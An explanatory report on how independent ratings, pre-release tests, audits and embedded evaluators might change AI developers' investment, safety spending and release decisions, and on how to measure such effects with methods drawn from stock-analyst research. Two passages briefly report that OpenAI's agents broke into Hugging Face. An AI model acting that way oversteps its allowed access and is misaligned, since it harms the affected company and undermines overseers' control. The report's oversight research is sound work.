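# Do independent evaluations and ratings change what AI developers invest in and release?

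## Outside assessments of AI developers and how they could change a decision

An outside assessment of an AI developer is a judgement of the company or its models by a body the company does not control. Government institutes, non-profits, consultancies and benchmarking firms make these assessments. Some give grades, some test a model before its release, and since the autumn of 2026 a few have placed staff inside developers' offices. Supporters hope that this scrutiny changes what developers build, what they spend on safety and what they release.

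In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank on AI safety, ranked nine leading developers and placed the French company Mistral last, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Suppose that Mistral publishes a detailed safety policy six months later. Mistral could have had a draft since the spring, or it could be responding to a large customer's request or a legal deadline, though the institute might well credit its ranking. The ranking caused the policy only if Mistral would otherwise have published nothing, or something weaker, or the same thing later. Researchers can't observe what Mistral would have done without the ranking, so they have to estimate it, usually from what comparable developers did when nobody ranked them.

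### Four kinds of assessment

A published rating is a grade or score that compares developers. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking, seven researchers and governance experts graded companies in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company earned an A in any category. The graders used public data and what the companies chose to share. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. When a developer does respond, the graders read its own description of its practices, as in the OpenAI survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published. The institute, a non-profit funded by donations, pays for the ranking itself. The ranking's readers are journalists, policymakers and members of the public who want a short verdict. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency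 Index is also a rating, but it awards points for disclosure. One point in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, depends on whether the developer names its web crawler and explains how site owners can opt out.

In a pre-release test, an outside body examines the model itself before launch. In its survey answers, OpenAI names the US and UK government institutes as testers, along with private groups such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Assessors of OpenAI's o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the final candidates for launch. Some testers work with weaker safeguards than the public will have. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute has run cyber-attack exercises on OpenAI models with the filters for cyber requests switched off,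 to measure the underlying capability. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, while METR raises its own money and received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that other evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding. The developer reads the results first, and the public usually gets a summary in the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Some system cards do not name the evaluators.

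An audit examines the developer as well as its model. The auditor uses information that outsiders do not normally have to check the developer's safety claims and compare its practices with a standard. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it says it used unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Embedded evaluators go further and work inside the developer for weeks or months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations. Depending on the task, their assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The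 engagements vary widely in size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models' behaviour.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer because a test of the finished model comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally, and that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. There is no settled way to pay for embedded work. Anthropic funds the consultancy Accenture directly and has discussed pilots with non-profits that would spend their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic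 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Assessors also write for different readers, METR for the public and Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Leaderboards rank models by their scores on a common set of tests. Most measure capability, including a well-known one published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In December 2026 the company added a safety ranking, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The ranking combines five sets of tests and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so that a model can't win by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and drew up an accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also develop models. It tests closed models through the same public endpoints that customers use, so it learns nothing about a developer's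 internal practices. The ranking is meant for users and managers choosing a model to buy.

### Investment, safety spending and release

Investment means the money and computing power that a developer commits to new models, data centres and products. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that it devotes to making models safe or testing whether they are. The release decision covers whether, when and to whom the developer makes a model available, and with what safeguards. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was skilled at exposing security weaknesses. In June the US government barred the company from releasing it to foreigners, then lifted the ban on June 30. The company's judgement and a government order both shaped that release, so a study of outside assessments would have to separate the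 assessors' influence from both.

An effective assessment does not necessarily reduce investment, increase safety spending or delay releases. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make buyers and investors more confident, which would raise investment and could speed up deployment. Safety budgets could fall while testing improves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, notes that outside specialists spare a developer from "maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". A researcher who measures safety effort by counting staff would record that as a decline, even if testing had improved.

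### The case for third-party assessment

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest argument that outside scrutiny would improve developers' decisions. They see two weaknesses in self-assessment. First, developers cannot foresee every risk of their systems, partly because close-knit teams dismiss their own doubts. Second, the company judging whether a model is safe also wants to release it, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. An independent auditor brings different expertise and has no launch date to meet. An auditor that visits several developers can also share safeguards that work.

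The proposed audits go well beyond current practice. As of December 2025, according to the paper, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, assessments were snapshots of systems that kept changing, and participation was voluntary. The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best existing work and would serve as a baseline. The paper recommends level 2, which gives auditors more access and covers the whole company, for the most advanced developers in the near term. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Private auditors would do most of the auditing because governments struggle to keep the necessary experts, and public bodies would set minimum standards and punish negligent audits.

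The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the evidence that assessment changes behaviour is much thinner. It consists mainly of pre-release tests by the UK and US institutes that found problems which developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues write only that, more widely, anticipating a review "may encourage" earlier spending on safeguards. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for that work. The paper's history of other industries is also hard to interpret, because a disaster can frighten companies into better conduct with or without outside assessment. US drug approval, for example, became mandatory after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people.

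### How an assessment could move a decision

Outside assessments can change a decision most directly by finding a fault that the developer did not know about. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find errors in the original procedure or biases in its scoring, and outsiders with their own methods can find risks that internal tests miss. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that developers have brought in outside researchers to find loopholes that the companies had missed. OpenAI credits third-party tests with shaping its deployment decisions. These accounts come largely from developers and people in the field, who have reasons to speak well of the arrangement, but the mechanism is plausible. It does not depend on publicity, since a developer can repair a fault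 that it learns of in a confidential report. It does depend on access, because a rating compiled from public documents can show a developer how it compares with its rivals but is unlikely to reveal a fault in an unreleased model. The developer also has to take the findings seriously. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

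An assessment can also influence a developer indirectly, by leading a hospital to choose another supplier, an investor to ask for a lower price, an engineer to turn down a job, or a regulator to open an inquiry. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that transparency allows consumers, the public and policymakers to make better-informed decisions. Brundage and colleagues add that if buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful ones bear the cost of safety while their rivals make the same claims and spend less. A trustworthy audit lets a careful developer charge more for its extra care. It also gives insurers, some of whom now exclude AI harms altogether, a basis for setting premiums. An assessment can have these effects only if the result reaches people who did not already know it and can act on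 it.

A third party's presence may deter misconduct as well, even when the assessor finds nothing. Let *g* be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, such as skipping a safety test to launch earlier, *L* what it loses if somebody notices, and *p* the chance of that. On a simple cost-benefit view, the developer cuts the corner when

*g* > *p* × *L*.

If a developer gains 10 by cutting a corner and loses 100 if someone notices, it comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of being noticed is below 10%. An assessor who raises that chance from 5% to 15% changes the decision. The developer is responding to the prospect of a report, so the change comes before any report is published, and a researcher who looked only at what happened after publication would miss it.

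Finally, managers may simply dislike coming last. Rank can matter to them even if no customer reads the table, because rivals, recruits and their own staff do. xAI fell three places in the July 2026 edition, and a developer can fall just because others improved. If managers care about rank itself, such a fall should prompt a response even when the developer's own practices have not deteriorated. The effort should then go to whatever the graders score, which creates a risk of gaming, or raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure. A developer may also dispute the ranking instead of changing its practices. Mistral responded to its last place by saying that the institute's framework did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models.

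| Channel | If the report stays private | When behaviour should change | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor finds an unknown fault | Still works | After the finding, often before release | Deep access, and methods unlike the developer's own |
| Buyers, investors, staff or regulators learn the result | Fails, unless the developer shows them the report | After publication, once those readers react | Surprising results, and developers that depend on those readers |
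| Misconduct becomes easier to notice | Works if the assessor can alert someone with power to punish | Before and during the assessment | Little existing scrutiny and a heavy penalty |
| Managers care about rank | Fails, unless managers see their rivals' grades | After one edition and before the next | Low or falling places, and items that graders score |

An outside assessment may influence a developer in several ways at once, but some observations favour one explanation. A developer that repairs an unreleased model after a confidential test is not responding to its place in a public ranking. If a developer rewrites its published policies just before the next edition of a rating, it is probably responding to the rating rather than to a newly discovered technical fault.

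### When others are already watching

External monitoring is the scrutiny a developer already faces from regulators, investors, analysts, the press and other assessors. Two monitors are substitutes if each matters less when the other is present, and complements if each matters more.

In the corner-cutting example, an assessor can be a substitute for other pressures on the developer or a complement to them. If the loss from exposure is 100 and investigative journalists have already raised the chance of notice from 5% to 15%, the developer no longer cuts the corner. An assessor who raises the chance further adds nothing, so the assessor and the journalists are substitutes. If the loss is only 20, because nobody can fine the developer, an assessor who raises the chance from 5% to 15% raises the expected loss from 1 to 3, well short of the gain of 10. A regulator whose fines raise the loss to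 100 would not deter the developer alone either, because at a 5% chance of notice the expected loss is only 5. Together they raise the expected loss to 15, which stops the developer, so the assessor and the regulator are complements.

Existing scrutiny also makes it hard to tell what caused a decision. When OpenAI let in its embedded assessors in November 2026, its agents had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face, California had just sued it, and it had signed a White House accord that called for independent assessments. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to let the assessors in, but Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". The pressure may have led OpenAI to accept the assessors, and it could also be the cause of any later improvement in OpenAI's conduct.

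### Why study ordinary companies

Direct evidence is scarce because there are so few AI developers and so much affects them at once. There is more evidence on stock analysts and company ratings. Much like evaluators of AI developers, analysts assess companies from the outside. They study accounts, question managers and publish forecasts, and they follow thousands of companies. Sometimes a company loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, such as a brokerage closing, and researchers can then see what its managers do with one fewer observer. Analysts can also influence companies through similar channels, since they inform investors, may notice misconduct and give managers a public standard to meet.

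The comparison has limits. A listed manufacturer may have dozens of close peers, whereas the July 2026 ranking covered nine developers, which differ in size, home country and whether they let users download their models. Several also have no publicly traded shares, so a poor grade could not show up in a share price. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, were still preparing for possible stock-market listings in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Google's and Meta's shares are traded, but their prices reflect much larger businesses, so a safety grade may barely affect them.

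The largest difference is who gets hurt. An analyst who exposes wasteful spending or false accounts protects shareholders, who have the motive and the votes to demand a change. The risks of advanced AI fall heavily on people who own no part of the developer and who, as Brundage and colleagues stress, have little ability to examine or contest its decisions. Shareholders who learn that a company has skimped on safety may still prefer an earlier launch if they expect others to bear most of the damage, though they may lose money if an accident brings lawsuits or drives customers away. Evidence that analysts discipline managers on behalf of investors therefore applies only partly to outside assessments of AI developers, and least where safety and profit conflict.

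## Measuring the decision and finding what would have happened anyway

To find out whether an assessment changed a developer's decision, a researcher first chooses an outcome that outsiders can observe and date, then lists what else could have changed it, and then estimates what the developer would have done without the assessment. Researchers who choose the outcome last can usually find one that supports their conclusion. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which set out the dangers developers test for and how they will respond. All except xAI had also weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, so a researcher could find that safety policy had improved or worsened depending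 on which of these outcomes they chose.

### Step one: an outcome with a date

Investment is the easiest decision to document, at least for developers that publish accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, dates from October 26. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and serving free users took at most an estimated $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, up from about half in the first half of 2025. The split is more useful than the total because it shows how much a developer prioritises future models over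 current customers. But it combines safety research with the training of new models, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides who gets computing power.

Large investments respond slowly. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so contracts signed in 2025 determine much of its computing bill for late 2026. A study of the July 2026 ranking should therefore look at contracts signed after July, and at how easily the developer can leave them. Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, which supplies it with Nvidia chips, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. If an assessment made Anthropic's managers more cautious, the effect would probably appear first in the SpaceXAI agreement.

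Capital expenditure, the usual measure of investment, can miss spending by developers that rent their equipment. Anthropic's leases with the chipmaker Broadcom alone come to about $161 billion. Funding rounds have clear dates and sizes, but they depend as much on investors' willingness to invest as on managers' plans. Losses are a worse guide because they can include large accounting charges. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that grew with its valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier.

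Safety spending is much harder to find. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research, counting each person once. Of the five developers that returned the survey, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams. Even full answers would be hard to compare. Z.ai's staff work on immediate product safety, such as blocking prompts that get around a model's safeguards, whereas OpenAI's list includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. A developer could also double its count by relabeling another team as safety research.

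Figures for computing power can mislead even when a developer publishes them. The 20% reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* is extra computing on top of the inference (the running of a model) that OpenAI monitors, not a fifth of OpenAI's budget, and it varies with the workload. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* wrongly describes it as 20% of companies' resources, but the article corrects this. If a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power and monitors 100 of them, monitoring adds 20 units, about 2% of the total.

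OpenAI's spending on monitoring can also grow without any new decision. Xataka reports that OpenAI requires monitoring for certain training and tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of its more advanced Astra model. As more models reach that level, spending rises. A researcher who saw spending rise after a poor grade would need to check whether OpenAI had changed the rule or just had more models covered by it.

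Testing time is also poorly documented. The Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release, but it offered only broad ranges as answers. At least two developers chose "more than two weeks", and the next option was "more than three weeks", so an increase from 15 days to 20 would not show. The questionnaire also listed outdated flagship models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Anthropic referred readers to its document on Claude Opus 4.7. The institute leaves out spending to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft because companies rarely disclose it and the institute cannot verify what they do disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nearly all leading developers publish capability scores, but few publish scores on tests of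 responsible AI, such as fairness or resistance to misuse.

A developer can decide to delay a release, restrict access, add safeguards or cancel the release. Measuring a delay requires the original launch date, which developers often keep private. A cancellation counts only if the developer had meant to release the model, and the public probably never hears about many abandoned models. Safeguards can also change without public notice. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its safety tests and its release, and that the summary it published with the model did not mention them.

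Models also become available in stages, so researchers need to record a date for each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work on its model after the company had deployed it broadly among its own staff. Their results came too late to delay that internal deployment, though they could still have delayed the public launch. A researcher who recorded only the public launch would overlook the earlier decision.

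Developers can change some of these measures with little effort. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a public statement against building superintelligence, and a company can do both in an afternoon. A safety framework takes longer to write, but reviewers found that these frameworks often lack measurable limits, without which they constrain nobody. Restricting a finished model is far more expensive. Anthropic earned about $630 million in an average week of the first half of 2026, so keeping a flagship model from most customers means giving up substantial revenue. Expensive changes are better evidence of an assessor's influence, although a developer can make them for unrelated reasons.

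| Measure | Date to record | How cheaply can a developer improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts | Signature, plus the first date on which the developer can cancel | Expensively: the sums are binding |
| Safety staff | Start dates, with a fixed definition of safety work | Cheaply, by reclassifying people |
| Computing power for monitoring | Change in the rule on what the developer monitors | At some cost, though the figure also rises with use |
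| Published safety framework | First publication and each revision | Cheaply, if it contains no measurable limits |
| Delay or cancellation | Planned and actual launch dates | Cheaply if the plan was secret, expensively if customers were waiting |
| Restricted access | Date of each stage and who gets the model | Expensively: the developer loses sales |

The assessor's own score is a readily available outcome measure, but it can change because the assessor changed the test. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. A new member also joined the expert panel, whose members decide how much weight each indicator deserves. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. The fall may reflect worse conduct, but the new indicators could also have contributed. Separating the two effects would require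 recalculating the score on the 35 shared indicators.

### Step two: what else could explain the change

New laws could also explain why the safety frameworks became longer. The institute notes that developers updated them as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, and it lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among developers' obligations. Governments also intervene in individual releases. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of launch, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

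Incidents and a developer's own tests can prompt the same decisions as outside evaluations. When OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. Companies choose which reasons to publish, so outside assessors may still have played a part, but these two events could account for the slowdown without them. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database logged 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, although the database's editors rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases.

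A company that grows quickly hires more people in every role. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If its safety team tripled over the same period, the assessors might have had nothing to do with it. Dividing safety spending by revenue doesn't solve this problem, because even a tenfold increase in safety spending would have been a fall relative to revenue. It is safer to report the amount spent on safety, its share of research spending and its share of revenue, and to be suspicious of a claim that assessments increased safety investment if only one of these measures supports it.

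Rivals' launches can also lead a developer to release sooner. Some developers now say they would pause only if their competitors did the same, which makes one company's release decision depend on another's. A developer that planned a month of extra testing might cut that to two weeks when a competitor launches first. A researcher who saw only the two-week delay would underestimate how long the developer had been willing to wait.

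The date a researcher assigns to a decision determines which events could have caused it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on November 16. The White House accord and California's lawsuit both came between those dates, so either could have caused the decision only if it was made in November. The two dates may also mark different decisions, since Mowshowitz argues that the agreements give the assessors much less access than Altman had promised.

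#### Anticipation

Developers often know an assessment is coming and can act before its results come out. The Future of Life Institute emailed the survey for its index on April 20, 2026, stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and published its grades in July. A developer that wanted a better grade had about six weeks after the survey arrived to publish a new policy. It could have started earlier, because the index appears twice a year and most indicators carry over from one edition to the next.

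Suppose a developer scores 40 in March, publishes new policies in May that raise its score to 46, and reaches 50 in August. If the rating caused the whole rise, its effect was 10 points. Comparing June with August would show only 4 of those points, because it misses the improvement in May. When developers improve in anticipation of an assessment, its effect usually looks smaller than it was. But the estimate can be too high if a developer holds back a policy it finished in February until after the grades appear, to look responsive.

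To capture changes a developer makes in anticipation of an assessment, a researcher has to take the first measurement before the developer could have known about it. This is possible for the first edition of a rating. But the July 2026 index was the fourth edition, and every developer included in earlier editions had been expecting it for months. Even then, a researcher can check whether changes cluster just before the assessor's cutoff date for evidence.

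#### Selection

Assessed developers differ from unassessed ones even before any assessment. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard of model capability, their continued investment in advanced models and their region. Companies at the top of such a leaderboard tend to have more money, more staff and more attention from regulators than lower-ranked ones. If they also spend more on safety, that doesn't show that the rating caused the spending.

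Developers also choose whether to cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and they took the top five places in the index. Their scores averaged 1.83 on a scale where a C is worth 2, while the four companies that did not answer averaged 0.58. This gap could exist even if taking part does not make a company safer. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, and companies that expect a bad grade may see little point. Answering also raises the score directly, because the institute counts it as an indicator and because the answers give reviewers more evidence. xAI answered for earlier editions but stopped in 2026, the year it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering may have lowered its grade, or indifference to safety may explain both the lower grade and the decision not to answer.

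Assessors also choose which models to test. OpenAI told the institute that METR had limited capacity and was already working on a longer assessment of the company, so it decided not to test GPT-5.5 directly. If testers give priority to the models that worry them most, the tested models will look more dangerous than the untested ones, no matter how much good the tests do. Selection can therefore make an assessment look better or worse than it is.

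### Step three: estimating the missing outcome

The effect of an assessment on a developer is

effect = outcome with the assessment − outcome without it,

with both outcomes measured for the same developer at the same time. A researcher only ever sees one of them. Comparing an assessed developer with an unassessed one substitutes a different company for the missing outcome, and the result contains an error:

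observed gap = effect + (what the assessed developers would have done anyway − what the unassessed developers did).

The term in brackets measures the selection problem. If the assessed developers would have scored 15 points higher than the others even without the assessment, the assessment accounts for 5 points of an observed 20-point gap.

Comparing developers of similar size, revenue and model capability removes the error that comes from differences in those factors, but not the error from differences nobody has measured. For example, founders who worry more about accidents may both invite assessors in and spend more on safety. Controlling for something the assessment itself changes can also introduce a new error. If a good grade brings a developer more customers and the extra revenue pays for more safety staff, holding revenue constant hides part of the grade's effect. Researchers should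 therefore use controls measured before the assessment.

*Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) shows that ordinary controls can fail badly. The study tested whether stock analysts make companies' accounts more reliable. An ordinary regression suggested that companies with more analysts had slightly less reliable accounts. But analysts choose which companies to follow, and a company's investment opportunities can both attract analysts and affect its accounts. Irani and Oesch therefore also looked at companies that lost an analyst because two stockbrokers merged, and found that their accounts became less reliable. The estimated effect of analysts was roughly ten times larger than in the ordinary regression, and in the opposite direction.

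#### Difference-in-differences

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. For AI developers the formula would be

estimate = (assessed after − assessed before) − (unassessed after − unassessed before).

In an invented example, the safeguards on released models are scored out of 100. Scores rise from 40 to 58 for assessed developers and from 36 to 47 for comparable unassessed developers.

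| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed developers | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Unassessed developers | 36 | 47 | 11 |
| Difference | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The rise of 18 points among the assessed developers overstates the effect of the assessments. The unassessed developers gained 11 points, perhaps because of a new law or better tools, so the estimated effect is 18 − 11 = 7 points. The assessed developers would probably have reached 51 without the assessments. Comparing the groups only at the end would also give too high an estimate, 11 points, because the assessed developers started 4 points ahead.

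Researchers usually calculate the same number with a regression, which lets them add controls:

score = *a* + *b* × After + *c* × Assessed + *d* × (After × Assessed) + controls + error.

"After" equals 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one, and "Assessed" equals 1 for assessed developers and 0 for the others. In the example without controls, *a* is 36, the unassessed developers' starting score. The general rise *b* is 11, the assessed developers' initial lead *c* is 4, and the estimated effect *d* is 7. The four add up to 58, the assessed developers' final score.

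The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assessment, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. The groups can start at different levels, so having careful founders biases the estimate if it makes a company improve faster, but not if it keeps the company's score higher by the same few points every year. If the assessed developers had already been gaining 3 points more than the others in each earlier period, and would have continued to do so, the assessment would account for only 4 of the 7 points.

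No one can test the assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. But a researcher can look in earlier data for signs that it is false. Irani and Oesch moved the date of each merger by a year and ran the calculation again. If a merger that hasn't happened yet appears to change a company's accounts, something else must be changing them. They also compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones, since large companies tend to have more analysts and may also keep better accounts. Passing these checks makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. If a developer suffers a serious incident in the same month as its first assessment, its earlier record will look normal, but the estimate will still be wrong.

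This method is hard to apply to AI developers. The July 2026 index covered most of the companies at the frontier, so the unassessed ones are generally smaller and less advanced, and their scores may change differently. Researchers also have to decide how much time to leave between the two measurements. Irani and Oesch compared the last financial year that ended before a merger with the first that began after it, so for a merger in May 1997 they would compare a company's 1996 accounts with its 1998 accounts. A two-year gap gives managers time to react, but in that time an AI developer may release several models and face new laws. A three-month gap would exclude more of those other causes but may be too short for a safety team to hire anyone. With only a handful of developers in each group, a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

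### Low scores that recover by themselves

A developer that comes last in a ranking may score higher next time even if nobody there has read it. Every score depends partly on luck, such as which reviewers graded the company or whether an embarrassing incident happened just before the deadline. The lowest-scoring company probably had bad luck as well as bad practices, and its luck will probably be better next time. Statisticians use the term "regression to the mean" for this tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average.

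Suppose that 60% of the spread in scores (strictly, of their variance) reflects lasting differences between developers and the rest is luck that starts afresh with each edition. If the average stays the same, then

expected next score = average + 0.6 × (current score − average).

A developer that scores 20 points below the average should score 12 points below it next time, a gain of 8 points even if the rating has no effect. A developer 20 points above the average should lose 8 points, and critics might then accuse it of complacency.

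Mistral scored 0.33 in the July 2026 index, and the average of the nine companies was 1.27. Assuming the same 60% of that gap lasts, Mistral's next score would be about 0.71 even if the company did nothing. xAI's 0.65 earned an F and Alibaba's 0.87 a D-, so Mistral could plausibly move up a grade by luck alone. The lasting share may well be higher than 60%, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind repeatedly lead the index. Outsiders cannot easily estimate this share because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Differences between those grades would show how much chance affects a score.

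Difference-in-differences does not automatically solve this problem. If a government institute picks developers that have just had a very bad year, they will tend to recover faster than typical unassessed developers, and the difference will look like an effect of the assessment. A fairer comparison uses unassessed developers that had an equally bad year. Averaging several earlier scores also helps, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

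### When unassessed developers react too

Difference-in-differences assumes that an assessment leaves unassessed developers alone. In practice they can read their rivals' grades and reports, copy a safeguard that pleased the graders, or prepare for the day when someone assesses them. These reactions are spillovers, and they bias the estimate because they change the group that is supposed to show what would have happened without the assessment:

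estimate = true effect on assessed developers − spillover to unassessed developers.

In the invented example, the unassessed developers gained 11 points. If 3 of those points came from copying their assessed rivals, they would have gained only 8 without the assessments. The true effect on the assessed developers is then 18 − 8 = 10 points, so the estimate of 18 − 11 = 7 is too low. With this method, an assessment that improved every company equally would appear to have no effect.

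Comparing assessed with unassessed developers overstates the effect of assessment if the unassessed ones respond by becoming less careful. Suppose outside testers cause an assessed developer to delay a model by three weeks, and an unassessed rival launches a week earlier than planned to win the waiting customers. The difference in launch dates grows by four weeks, although the testers delayed the assessed model by only three. The benefit to the public may be smaller still, since one developer became more careful and the other less so.

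Spillovers are likely when a few companies compete for the same customers and staff. Excluding the closest rivals from the comparison group reduces the resulting bias, but it also removes the developers most similar to the assessed ones. If close rivals are included and probably improved in response to the assessment, the difference-in-differences estimate is best read as a minimum for the effect on the assessed developers.

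### A checklist for claims that an assessment worked

1. What did the developer change, and on what date? A new policy document is weaker evidence than a lost sale or a binding contract.
2. Did the researchers choose that outcome before they saw the results?
3. Did the assessor use the same questions, weights and graders both times?
4. When did the developer learn that the assessment was coming, and does the first measurement predate it?
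5. Who decided that this developer would take part, and did they choose it because it was already doing unusually well or badly?
6. Which laws, incidents, rival launches, internal tests or jumps in revenue fell in the same months?
7. How much did comparable unassessed developers change, and had the two groups moved together before?
8. Could those unassessed developers have reacted to the assessment as well, and would that make the estimate too low or too high?

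## Evidence from stock analysts and the firms they cover

Stock analysts at brokerages advise clients whether to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. The average of the analysts' earnings forecasts for a company becomes a target for its managers, and the share price usually falls when the company misses it. *Analyst Coverage and Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) cites a survey of 401 US financial executives in which 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

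Analysts might therefore improve a company's decisions by catching mistakes and informing investors, or worsen them by pushing managers to chase the next forecast. Because analysts choose which companies to follow, counting them doesn't show which effect they have. He and Tian (2012), in *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage*, suggest that talented managers both attract analysts and produce more inventions, which makes heavily followed companies look more inventive than analysts' influence alone would make them. Even so, in a simple comparison, companies with more analysts produce fewer patents. When He and Tian correct for analysts' choices, the estimated reduction in patents nearly doubles.

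According to *Information Spillovers*, a study of share prices, the ideal experiment would force analysts to stop following randomly chosen companies. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers instead use brokerage exits, in which brokers close or merge.

### How a brokerage exit works

Morgan Stanley merged with another broker, Dean Witter Reynolds, on May 31, 1997. Both had been covering the same 180 companies, and the merged broker did not need two analysts for each. Morgan Stanley had 89 analysts before the merger and Dean Witter had 39, but the combined broker kept only 84. Many of the 180 companies therefore lost an analyst for a reason unrelated to their own conduct. Closures of research departments have a similar effect, because brokers tend to close them when their own income from trading and investment banking falls.

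He and Tian's procedure is typical. They searched a database of earnings forecasts to identify brokers that disappeared between 1993 and 2005, then used press reports and merger records to find out why, which gave them 17 closures and 42 mergers. They selected the companies that lost exactly one analyst as a result and matched each with up to three companies that lost none but were similar in industry, number of analysts, past patents and recent growth in patents. They then compared how patenting changed in the two groups from the two years before the broker disappeared to the two years after. This is the difference-in-differences estimate from the previous section, with the loss of an analyst in place of an assessment.

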